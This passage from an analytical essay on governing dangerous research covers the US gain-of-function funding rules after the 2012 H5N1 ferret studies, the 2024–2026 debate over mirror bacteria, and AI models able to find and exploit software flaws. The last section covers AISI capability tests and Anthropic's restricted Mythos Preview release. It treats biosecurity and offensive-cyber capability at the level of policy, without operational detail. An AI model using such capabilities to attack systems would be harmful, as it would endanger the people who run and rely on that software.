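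No known outbreak has come from the ferret viruses, but the record is too short to settle how risky the experiments are. Even if each laboratory had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year, two laboratories working for fifteen years would have a 97 per cent chance of causing none. Fouchier's figure depends on every precaution working as intended, and failures that nobody has thought of could easily be more likely than the ones he counted.

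The expected benefits are also uncertain. A list of warning signs is useful only if somebody collects and examines samples in time, and H5N1 had been spreading among American dairy cows for months before anyone identified it there in March 2024. A wild virus may also become transmissible through different changes from those found in the laboratory. The vaccine argument seems weaker than the surveillance argument, since manufacturers can prepare vaccines against wild strains without making those strains spread better.

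Misuse is a separate danger from accident. Better laboratory precautions can reduce the risk of an escape, but they do not stop a reader from repeating a published experiment elsewhere. The reader would still need skill and equipment, so publication does not enable everyone to make a weapon.

### Reviews and pauses, 2012 to 2025

The government issued its first policy on dual-use biology on 29 March 2012, the day before the board reversed its position. The policy required agencies that fund life sciences research to identify dual-use projects, evaluate their risks and benefits, and manage the risks (Federal Register, 2014). It covered 15 pathogens and toxins, including H5N1. In September 2014 the government added duties for the universities and other institutions that received the funding.

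Several safety failures at federal laboratories also became public that summer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax, and one of its flu laboratories had sent out a sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. None of these failures involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made it harder to argue that careful laboratories do not make such mistakes.

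On 17 October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for experiments expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals or more transmissible between them. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. NIH lifted the funding pause on 19 December 2017, when the health department introduced a review group to weigh the dangers and benefits of proposals and suggest ways to reduce the risks. But the funding agency chose which proposals to send to the group and sent only a handful. The group allowed both Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work to resume.

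In 2022 scientists at Boston University altered the virus that causes COVID-19 and tested it on mice, and NIH rebuked the university for not asking permission. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) points out that the altered virus was less lethal than the original, contrary to alarming headlines, but also that the dispute exposed gaps in federal regulation. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIH money had only helped develop the tools, which shows how oversight through grants can shift a dispute from safety to funding.

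The pandemic had also drawn attention to American-funded studies in Wuhan that manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), which reproduces an article from *Science*, gives this as a reason why the White House announced in May 2024 that its rules would cover more experiments. The new rules also merged the policies of 2012, 2014 and 2017. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in the *New York Times* that Lipsitch gave the new rules an A minus. He found them much clearer than the old guidance but objected that the public would learn too little about the research under review.

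The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave the White House science office 120 days to revise or replace the policy. The Congressional Research Service (2025) noted that it was unclear whether, in the meantime, the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy was meant to cover.

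The 120-day deadline for the replacement policy passed at the start of September 2025. That month Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had briefly advised NIH on the policy, told Reason (2025) that he was very disappointed, and the magazine reported signs that NIH was still funding risky virus research. The White House released the policy on 28 July 2026, nearly eleven months late.

### The prohibition of July 2026

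*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came 14 years and 7 months after the biosecurity board asked for details of the ferret experiments to be withheld. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the policy the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). A voluntary halt, a funding pause or the 2025 suspension had stopped at least some of this work for a little over a third of that period.

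The policy prohibits federal funding for research on a biological agent if the research meets two conditions. It must seek, achieve or have a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms;
- disrupting a useful immune response or the protection that a vaccine gives;
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other treatments, or harder to detect;
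- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- creating or restoring an eradicated or extinct agent, as scientists did with the 1918 flu virus in 2005.

The research must also be capable of causing "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that impairs the health system or serious losses in farm trade. The 2012 policy included almost the same seven outcomes, but it applied them only to 15 listed agents and required a review. The government now applies them to any microbe or toxin that can harm a living thing, and it withholds funding from such research.

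Before applying for a grant, a lead researcher must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If it might, the researcher and a university committee must assess its risks and benefits and plan how to keep it from becoming prohibited research. A single independent review body then advises the funding agency, normally within 90 days. Officials can request a decision within 30 days in a declared emergency or when national security requires it. The body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers said their work was not covered.

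A researcher whose project unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A researcher or institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding and be barred from new federal life sciences money for up to five years. Grant recipients must also accept that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay them. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses.

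The White House approved the text on 20 July, eight days before releasing it. The main deadlines, counted from the approval date, were as follows.

| Deadline | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days, 18 October 2026 | Funding agencies | Set up the independent review body |
| 120 days, 17 November 2026 | Funding agencies | Issue guidance to research institutions |
| 120 days, 17 November 2026 | Intelligence, agriculture, foreign affairs and health chiefs | List the foreign entities that may not receive funding |
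| 180 days, 16 January 2027 | Research institutions | Form a review committee of at least five experts and name a contact for the rules |
| 180 days, 16 January 2027 | Government departments | Put the conditions into every life sciences grant and contract |

According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), already suspended projects would stay suspended until the guidance and the review body were in place. With 90 days for the review, a harmless project stopped in the summer of 2025 could wait about a year and a half for a decision.

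### Complaints from both sides of the old argument

Lipsitch had asked for stricter controls for more than a decade, and he cautiously welcomed the executive order in 2025. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), he said the finished policy's effects could "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins who had praised much of the 2024 policy, thought the government intended to discourage all kinds of research on infectious disease.

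Both complaints can be right, because much depends on which work people think "could" cause serious harm to society. Biologists routinely give laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic to identify the ones they have altered. This may count as one of the seven outcomes, in which case only the second condition keeps it off the prohibited list. A nervous university might report hundreds of such projects, while a careless one might decide that its flu experiment could never cause a disaster. The independent body would then see that experiment only if the funding agency disagreed or an audit happened to select it.

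The text is also unclear about whether benefits should count. It begins by ruling out some research "in any circumstance", but a footnote to the definition tells officials to weigh the potential value of medical countermeasures against the harm.

The suspended projects show how much research a broad definition can cover. NIH had suspended 40 projects by 2025, about half of them involving tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report in *Science*. Tuberculosis is deadly, but it spreads slowly and antibiotics can treat it, so specialists do not usually expect it to cause a sudden pandemic. Other suspended projects studied antibodies against lethal viruses without using the viruses. Gronvall objects in the same report that scientists often cannot predict what an experiment will produce, which is why they do it. Yet a scientist who fails to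 recognise and report a prohibited result risks the five-year ban.

The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) supports strong oversight but warned that shutting down research in these broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks. Its members need grants for this research, so they have an interest in looser rules. Lipsitch does not share that interest, so his criticism of the wording is harder to dismiss.

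Officials can still narrow the definition in their guidance. The policy also ended a conflict of interest, because the agencies that want to fund a project no longer decide alone whether it is too dangerous. Under the 2017 framework, NIH could avoid an outside review by not asking for one.

### How far a funding condition reaches

As with recombinant DNA in the 1970s, officials could set conditions on grants without waiting for Congress. The White House also used grant conditions to oversee research the government does not fund. Any institution that receives federal life sciences money must now check all its life sciences projects against the definition, whoever funds them, and report each year any that meet or might meet it.

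Reporting a privately funded experiment does not stop it, however. The government only "strongly encouraged" institutions to prevent such work, and asked laboratories with no federal money to adopt similar checks voluntarily. It acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all of this research in the United States would take a new statute. Some existing laws do bind private laboratories. For example, anyone who keeps certain dangerous pathogens must register with the federal government, but this rule relies on a list and may miss dangers that nobody has thought to add.

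Foreign laboratories are even harder to control. In May 2013 a state institute in Harbin, China, published related experiments with H5N1, and American grant rules cannot stop another government from paying for such work. The United States had some influence over Fouchier's laboratory in Rotterdam because it helped fund it. The 2026 policy bars federal money for life sciences research in "countries of concern". This keeps American taxpayers from funding research that causes an accident there, but it also means the United States cannot set conditions on that research through funding. The administration has asked other countries to adopt similar restrictions.

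The 2026 policy cannot undo the publication of the 2012 papers, but it moves the main check to the grant application. The biosecurity board first considered the ferret experiments when the manuscripts were finished. Work done purely on a computer is still eligible for funding unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House plans to monitor advances in AI and biology rather than ban such work. A scientist may therefore use a federal grant to design a more dangerous virus, because the prohibition applies only to proposals to make one.

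Officials can change funding conditions much faster than Congress can change a law. SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026) reports that in October 2026 NIH revived a network that studies emerging diseases but forbade it to hunt for new viruses in wildlife. Researchers called the ban contrary to the network's purpose, according to the same article. Such decisions are easy to reverse, but an experiment can take years. Researchers who expect the rules to change again before they finish may choose another subject or another country.

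## Mirror bacteria, a danger recognised before the organism exists

The American policy of July 2026 also forbids federal money for creating mirror organisms, which nobody has made. They would be built from mirror images of the molecules in all known life. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave two universities nearly $4 million to work towards mirror cells. In December 2024 the scientists who led that work, Neal Devaraj and Farren Isaacs, joined 36 others in warning against making such cells.

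### Why handedness matters

A left hand and a right hand have the same parts in the same order, but no amount of turning makes one match the other. Many molecules also come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things almost always use only one of the two. The sugars in DNA are right-handed, and the amino acids in proteins are left-handed, except for glycine, which is symmetrical.

The two forms of a molecule behave alike except when they interact with something else that is handed. This happens constantly in a living body, because enzymes and sensors have to grip a molecule to break it down or detect it. The New York Times (2024) compares a natural enzyme acting on a mirror protein to someone twisting a jar lid whose thread runs the other way. Mirror glucose tastes as sweet as ordinary glucose but provides no calories, according to *Mirror Life* (2025), a blog post about the dispute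 over this research.

In theory, a bacterium made entirely of mirror molecules would live and divide normally because its parts would all fit one another, but they would fit badly with the defences of other organisms. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps that come before antibodies, as Ornes (2026) reports in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*. An immune response usually begins when sensors on certain cells bind to a molecule from the invader. These sensors are handed, so the body might never detect a mirror infection.

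Vaughn Cooper, a microbiologist at the same university, suspects that mirror bacteria would find enough food in the body to grow slowly, and that an infection the immune system missed would eventually kill. Antibiotics work by binding to a bacterium's proteins or DNA, so most would probably fail against mirrored ones. Other animals and plants also rely on sensors that recognise molecules by their handedness. In rivers and soil, viruses could not infect mirror bacteria and amoebae could not digest them, so the bacteria might take over whole ecosystems.

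Each step is plausible, but experiments have tested few of them. Critics point out that glycans, the sugar chains on cells, occur in both left- and right-handed forms, even in pathogens, and that immune systems recognise both. This is a good reason to doubt that mirror bacteria would be invisible to the immune system, but it does not show that the immune system could kill them once it detected them.

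*Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) describes computer simulations by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, which suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria. The evidence about immunity is weaker, but Paul-Enguerrand Fady, who works at the centre, thinks a laboratory could check fairly easily whether immune systems detect mirror molecules. The experiments he proposes would not require any technology that brings the creation of mirror bacteria closer.

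### From a research goal to a warning, 2019 to 2024

Some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in Northern Virginia in February 2019 to suggest ambitious projects for the US National Science Foundation to fund. Mirror bacteria were among their favourites. John Glass, who builds synthetic cells at the J. Craig Venter Institute in California, recalls that everybody thought the idea was cool. A mirror cell might reveal something about the origin of life, and it might also produce drugs that last longer in the body. Funders in China and Europe paid for related work.

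The National Science Foundation (2019) addressed safety in its record of the larger grant, worth $2.8 million over four years, writing that the work would help people to "safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". In UC San Diego's *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*, the university promised that the team would "assess the risks and rewards of mirror life", which left the assessment to the people who wanted to do the research.

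The concern about mirror bacteria came from outside the field. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, had been compiling files on catastrophic biological risks since about 2016, and a member of its biosecurity staff suggested looking into mirror life. In 2019 it began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT who had helped invent gene drives, which can spread a genetic change through a wild population. Esvelt grew more worried as he read about immunity and how microbes compete, but he lacked expertise in most of the subjects involved. In February 2022, at a restaurant near Washington, he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, and hoped Relman would tell him he was wrong.

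Neither Relman nor the ecologists, microbiologists and immunologists he consulted could find the mistake. From late 2023 a larger group treated the danger as a hypothesis and searched the literature for reasons to reject it. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who had shared in the NSF money, joined them and abandoned her work on mirror cells. Glass heard the argument in early 2024. He told Ornes that he started to feel ill as he realised where his past 20 years of research might lead.

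Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published *Confronting risks of mirror life* in *Science* in December 2024, alongside a 299-page technical report. This was almost six years after the workshop and 34 months after Esvelt's conversation with Relman. By then they had briefed the White House, NIH, the United Nations and the British and Singaporean governments. Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* quotes their conclusion that nobody should create mirror organisms "in the absence of compelling evidence for reassurance".

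### Why so few people had asked

A few scientists had raised the danger much earlier. After a research team reported making the first mirror protein in 1992, chemists at Purdue University wrote in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life, and that anyone hoping to synthesise life should consider this before starting. Synthetic biologists did not seriously follow up the warning. Relman says the argument seemed purely theoretical because a single protein is so far from a living cell.

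By 2019 the prospect of mirror bacteria was less theoretical, but the people who could have noticed worked in separate fields. According to Glass, chemists did not know how much progress biologists had made in building ordinary cells from scratch, and biologists did not know how large the chemists' mirror molecules had become. No immunologists or infectious disease specialists attended the workshop.

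Szilard could not show how a bomb might work until somebody discovered fission, but the group that studied mirror bacteria relied mainly on facts about immune sensors and predators that other specialists already knew. The workshop's participants might have had the same worry five years earlier if NSF had invited two or three of those specialists. Recognising the danger required somebody with the time and money to read across several fields, and with no plans to build the cell.

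A sceptic might object that one foundation, Coefficient Giving, paid for much of this. It funded Esvelt, one of its scientists helped persuade Glass, and it supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that some of those who gave the warning set up to continue the discussion. People whose job is to look for catastrophic risks may overestimate how many there are. But several of the 38 had wanted to do the research they were condemning. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025) also point out in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation* that Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the report independently and supported its main findings.

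### Meetings, pledges and a funding ban, 2025 to 2026

Participants at the Asilomar anniversary meeting in February 2025 signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Safeguards gained further support at a meeting at the Institut Pasteur in Paris. In September, scientists met in Manchester to discuss which kinds of research to rule out, but did not settle the question.

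The Dialogues Fund also asked the US National Academies to hold a workshop, which took place in Washington on 29 and 30 September 2025. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records the speakers' opinions without endorsing them. The speakers generally saw mirror molecules as useful and not very risky. They disagreed about mirror cells and left many questions open, including how quickly an immune system would respond to mirror proteins, whether mirror bacteria could survive outdoors, and whether any natural predator could eat them. One speaker thought it was too early to choose measures to reduce the risk.

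Research funders acted sooner than governments. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and several other American funders said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms. UKRI, the British government's main research funder, only added mirror biology to a list of topics with potential for misuse. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee, which can only advise, recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. Fady told Ireland he was disappointed that the major scientific bodies had not declared a moratorium at once. He thought a promise not to do research that leads directly to mirror life was a simple thing to ask.

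The American funding ban followed in July 2026, a little over 19 months after the article in *Science*. The government had taken more than 14 years to reach a similar ban on the bird flu experiments. The timing helped, because officials were already writing a policy on dangerous pathogens and could add mirror life with little extra work. The policy mentions mirror organisms only in a footnote, repeated in the definitions, under which creating them counts as a way of making a biological agent more harmful.

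On 31 July 2026 the research institute RAND published *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, which aims to prevent its creation anywhere in the world. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that governments cannot follow their usual practice of watching a technology develop and then managing the harm. They expect few reliable warning signs, and the first successful demonstration might also be the point of no return, when containment becomes impossible.

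They also reject secrecy, because the materials and skills already exist in many countries and a secret American programme would make rivals suspect a weapon. They want the United States to promise clearly that it will not develop mirror life, even if it suspects that others are doing so, and to work openly with China on shared risk assessments.

The funding policy makes that cooperation harder. According to Huxiu, it bars federal money for researchers in China, where a leading mirror-chemistry laboratory is based. American and Chinese scientists can still meet and compare results, but NIH could not pay a Chinese laboratory to help test whether immune cells detect mirror proteins.

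### The dispute over the mirror ribosome

Almost nobody publicly defends making mirror bacteria. The dispute is mostly about research that has other good uses but would also make the bacteria easier to create.

Mirror proteins last longer in the body than natural ones and are less likely to provoke unwanted immune reactions, so chemists hope to turn them into drugs for conditions from HIV to Alzheimer's disease. Mirror DNA might store information for a long time. Chemists can make such molecules without a mirror organism, but large ones are laborious to produce. Ribosomes are the structures in a cell that join amino acids into proteins, so a working mirror ribosome could produce mirror proteins in quantity. It would also be a critical part of any mirror cell.

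Scientists have proposed or accepted several places to stop.

| Where to stop | What could continue | Position of those involved |
|---|---|---|
| Before a mirror ribosome | Making mirror molecules by chemical methods | Adamala and some others see this as the natural line |
| After a mirror ribosome, but before using one in any cell | Manufacturing mirror proteins without cells | Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept this |
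| Before a mirror organism | All work on parts | Funders' pledges rule out work that aims at the organism |
| No special line for mirror research | Work that meets general guidelines on unnatural molecules and organisms | Zhu prefers guidelines of this kind |

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, has made the best-known case against early restrictions. In 2022 he and a colleague made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genes into mirror RNA. He argued in *Nature* in September 2025 that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. Nobody can yet assemble even a natural cell from its basic parts, and a mirror bacterium would require thousands of complex components. He thinks people should distinguish studying mirror molecules from creating mirror life, and expects that a mirror ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery. He compares a ban now to banning alternating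 current before electrification, or gene cloning before it gave patients insulin.

Zhu is probably right about how difficult mirror bacteria would be to make, and he knows the chemistry better than most of his critics. But that difficulty is a poor argument against banning the organism itself, because a ban on something nobody can yet make stops very little useful work. Kalra and colleagues would add that it is unsafe to wait until someone is close to making the organism if nobody can tell how close that is.

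The comparison with gene cloning also helps his opponents. Biologists paused some cloning experiments in 1974, and the pause didn't stop them from later using cloning to make insulin. But they could relax the rules as harmless experiments accumulated, and nobody could build a similar safety record for mirror bacteria without first making them.

Zhu's argument about medicine is harder to answer. Adamala replies in Smithsonian Magazine's *Scientists Weigh the Risks of Mirror Life* that ordinary biology could provide every benefit of mirror biology. That is a sweeping claim about drugs that chemists are still developing, and Zhu's prediction of much faster drug discovery depends on a tool nobody has. A rule against mirror ribosomes would also restrict Zhu's field, and Adamala has staked her reputation on the warning.

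The two also disagree about how hard it would be to get from a mirror ribosome to a mirror organism. Adamala thinks it would be fairly straightforward, whereas Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a tool for making proteins and a living thing. At the Washington workshop, some participants expected natural barriers to slow progress, and others asked how steep the "slippery slope" would be. Andy Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, ranks mirror organisms at about number 382 on his list of threats to humanity, but he told the workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line.

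A ban on mirror ribosomes would restrict only one of the two relevant fields. In the other, many biologists are trying to build an ordinary cell from non-living parts, for reasons unconnected with mirror life, and their methods could later work with mirror parts. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) explains that experts worry mainly about the two fields combining. Restricting synthetic cells as well would halt a much larger body of research that endangers nobody as long as the cells have natural handedness. A ban on mirror ribosomes therefore seems the less disruptive of the two restrictions, although scientists who want new drugs would bear most of the disruption.

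James Smith, who runs the Dialogues Fund, has suggested a compromise. Scientists would agree in advance on clear technical milestones, stop when they reach one, and weigh the evidence before they continue. This would let Zhu carry on with most of his present work. It only works if people choose the milestones before anyone's project, patent or career depends on passing them.

### Ten to thirty years

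RAND's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein and colleagues, 17 November 2026) says that scientists might be able to develop mirror life in the next ten to 30 years. The 2024 warning gave the same range, as did slides by the same group for the National Academies (2025). This agreement is weak confirmation, because the biologist Matthew Nicotra helped write both the warning and the RAND guide. The range also stayed the same for nearly two years, so officials should read it as a rough judgement, not a forecast of particular dates.

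The estimate depends mainly on how soon advances in the two fields can be combined. In *The story of mirror life* (2025), Jack Szostak, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who signed the warning, describes how chemists keep getting better at making mirror molecules while biologists are learning to build synthetic cells. Once both fields have advanced far enough, somebody will be able to make a mirror cell. Nobody has yet built a synthetic cell of ordinary handedness, so forecasters have to guess when somebody will do so and how long it would then take to repeat the work with mirror parts.

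More money could bring the creation of mirror bacteria considerably closer. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that the 2024 group thought success within a decade would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which lasted about 13 years and cost nearly $3.8 billion. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest that $500 million to $1 billion, perhaps with help from AI, might make it happen sooner. That is at most about a quarter of the genome project's cost, and many governments could afford it. Both papers say AI may make the work easier, but neither estimates by how much, so the lower end of the range is especially uncertain.

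Ten years would be too short for some of the earlier responses. A response as slow as the one to the bird flu experiments would arrive about four and a half years late if scientists could make mirror bacteria by December 2034, but about 15 years early if they needed until 2054. Officials cannot know which date is closer, so RAND's advice to start now on slow measures such as laws and treaties seems sound.

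### What the early warning has gained

Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* reports that all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria has stopped, as far as anyone in the field knows. The halt does not prove that the warning prevented any harm, because nobody could have made the organism yet. NSF's larger grant was due to end in August 2023 anyway.

In response to the warning, many of the people best able to make mirror bacteria publicly refused to do so before anyone had a product to protect. Makers of CFCs had factories and customers when chemists found the danger, and companies that edit embryos would lose their whole business under a ten-year moratorium. Hardly anyone would lose income if nobody made mirror bacteria. Cuéllar and colleagues draw a similar contrast with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage and which the United States had used before diplomats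 began to discuss controls.

The alarm could still turn out to be false. If immune systems can cope with mirror bacteria, or if the bacteria would starve outside the laboratory, then by not making them scientists will have given up some knowledge and perhaps a convenient way to make drugs. They could reverse that decision later, whereas a release of mirror bacteria as dangerous as the 38 scientists fear would be irreversible. This is a good reason not to make the organism, but a weaker one for restricting every kind of research that might help someone make it.

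### What pledges and funding bans leave uncovered

George Church, a Harvard geneticist who signed the 2024 warning, is sceptical of moratoriums. He says in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that only "the good guys" will sign up to one. He would rather track purchases of the materials needed to make mirror bacteria. He proposed a similar plan for dangerous pathogens about twenty years earlier, and since 2009 a group of companies that make DNA to order has checked its customers' orders. Several companies already sell short strands of mirror DNA, so the checks could begin with them. But drug researchers buy the same strands, so it is hard to tell from an order alone what the buyer intends.

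As with bird flu research, the American ban applies only to federal money. Under the 2026 policy, a group of officials will look into further rules or legislation for private work. In September 2026 Huxiu reported that no government had passed a law against making mirror life. A wealthy individual or company could therefore fund an attempt to make it in many countries without breaking any law written to prevent it.

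RAND's strategy describes three reasons why somebody might try to create mirror bacteria: they might not believe the warnings, think they could control the risk, or want a weapon. A pledge by funders reduces the first two dangers, because most scientists need grants and colleagues, but it does little about a military programme. A state that released mirror bacteria would endanger its own people, which ought to deter it, but might not if its leaders expected to have a cure. Experts who discussed such scenarios with RAND suggested banning mirror cells through the Biological Weapons Convention, though the Soviet Union signed that treaty and broke it with a secret weapons programme.

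Enforcing a ban would require a way to find violations. Speakers at the Washington workshop asked what tools could detect mirror molecules. In November 2026, Nield reported in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life. Detection could help inspectors examine a suspicious laboratory, but it would be much less useful after a release if containment is as hopeless as the 38 fear.

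Research on parts is the largest gap. A funder that promises not to support the creation of mirror life can still support better mirror enzymes, a mirror ribosome and a synthetic cell, each as a separate project with its own medical or scientific purpose. The U.S. government's definition has a similar weakness, since it covers only work that seeks to create a mirror organism or has a substantial risk of doing so. Reviewers must assess other work that might create one, but they must disregard outcomes that experts consider highly unlikely. Hardly any single step towards a mirror cell would create one by accident, so a project to build a mirror ribosome would probably keep its funding.

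The risk may also grow without anybody intending it. In March 2026 the scientific advisory board of the UN Secretary-General concluded that continued progress on mirror parts could make a mirror organism cheaper and easier to create, so more people might try. Sana Zakaria of RAND Europe has heard many scientists and officials say it is too early to intervene. She wants them to state which developments would show that it is time to do so, and who is responsible for watching for them. Under the American policy, researchers, universities and funding agencies share most of that responsibility, and they judge one project at a time.

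## AI models that can hack, and the American response in 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order stating that it created no mandatory licensing for new AI models. Ten days later his Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says the model behind both can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

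Officials worried about mirror bacteria may have ten years or more before anyone can make them. AI that could hack was already on sale, although the company selling it could still switch it off within hours.

### Expectations in 2021 and the pace since then

Hacking usually involves finding a flaw in software and writing an exploit, code that uses the flaw to make the software do something it should not. People had long expected computers to help with both. In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a contest in which machines, without human help, found and repaired flaws in software written for the event. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by 26 researchers, warned that AI would make cyberattacks cheaper and more common.

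In July 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI judged that Codex, an early model for writing computer code, did not make malicious software significantly easier to write, but they expected stronger models to bring further advances. Specialists therefore foresaw the direction of progress, but little in 2021 suggested that within five years a general-purpose model would break into a simulated company network on its own.

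The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. In one kind of test, called capture-the-flag, a model must find a weakness in a computer system and use it to retrieve hidden data. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that two years earlier the best models could barely complete beginner tasks. No model could complete expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73 per cent of the time.

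AI models improved at hacking faster than AISI had forecast. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete, measured by how long a human expert would need, was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At the eight-month rate, the tasks become nearly three times as long in a year, and at the 4.7-month rate, nearly six times. Two models released that spring exceeded even the faster trend.

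These models did not need special training in hacking. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity directly to its ability to understand and modify complex software. AISI also sees hacking skill as a by-product of general progress, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. This makes the danger hard to isolate, because a company cannot easily build a model that repairs complex software well but is bad at finding its weak points. In 1940, by contrast, physicists could withhold papers on fission and go on publishing the rest of physics.

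### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not put Mythos Preview on general sale. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. The company gave about 50 organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could look for flaws in their own software and in software that many others rely on. Anthropic (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners and promised up to $100 million in free use of the model.

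Glasswing was an attempt to use the adaptation buffer, the period between when a few actors first have a capability and when it becomes widely available. During that period, defenders can search their software and fix flaws that attackers would otherwise find later.

Anthropic chose who got early access to Mythos Preview. In late April the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had access, but CISA, the agency that protects civilian government networks, did not, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). The White House was still negotiating for wider access. By 2 June, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and the company was adding about 150 organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

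### From finding a flaw to installing the repair

Finding a flaw protects nobody by itself. Somebody must also confirm that it is real, write a fix, distribute the fix and install it on every affected machine. A head start protects a particular machine only if

time to find + time to fix + time to distribute + time to install < head start.

AI has made finding flaws much faster, and the delays now come mostly from the later steps. By 22 May Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, which anybody may use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic said that people, mostly at six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the flaws the model rated as serious. About 90 per cent were real, and 62 per cent were both real and serious. Checking takes skilled people, so most of the possible flaws were still unchecked.

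Openwall (2026), a mailing list for security specialists, reproduced the progress figures that Anthropic published in May. The security firm VulnCheck counted again in September, five months after Glasswing began.

| Open-source flaws in Anthropic's records | 22 May 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | about 26,000 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,500 |
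| Known to be fixed | 97 | 202 |

Maintainers thus fixed about 105 flaws in three and a half months, or 30 a month. At that rate they would need almost six years to clear the 2,096 reports that were open in September. The situation is probably better than this suggests, because some maintainers fix flaws without telling Anthropic and many of the flaws are minor. But several maintainers had asked the company to slow its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

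Large software makers moved faster. By the autumn some were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the volunteers and companies behind Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in its core in October (Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). The head start therefore helped most those who already had the staff to use it.

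Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on security, distrusted Anthropic's figures. In June he complained that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that the company expected people to trust it without seeing the details (Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unrepaired flaws, since attackers could use them. But without those details, outsiders could not judge how many of the 10,000 serious flaws in the partners' own products were as bad as the company said.

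Organisations are also slow to install fixes. ActiveState, a company that sells tools for managing open-source software, says they take more than 60 days on average to deal with a critical flaw. The company profits from concern about such delays, but the figure is plausible. Hospitals, banks and factories often have to test a fix before installing it, because a bad one can stop their systems.

If a software maker used Mythos Preview on 7 April and distributed a fix two weeks later, a customer who took 60 days to install it would be protected on day 74, counting from 7 April. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale on day 63 and relied on its safeguards to extend the head start.

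Distributing a fix also puts anyone who has not yet installed it in more danger, because attackers can use the fix to find the flaw. The danger is greater if attackers have a model that can quickly write an exploit for a known flaw.

### A real jump in exploiting flaws, and an unclear one in finding them

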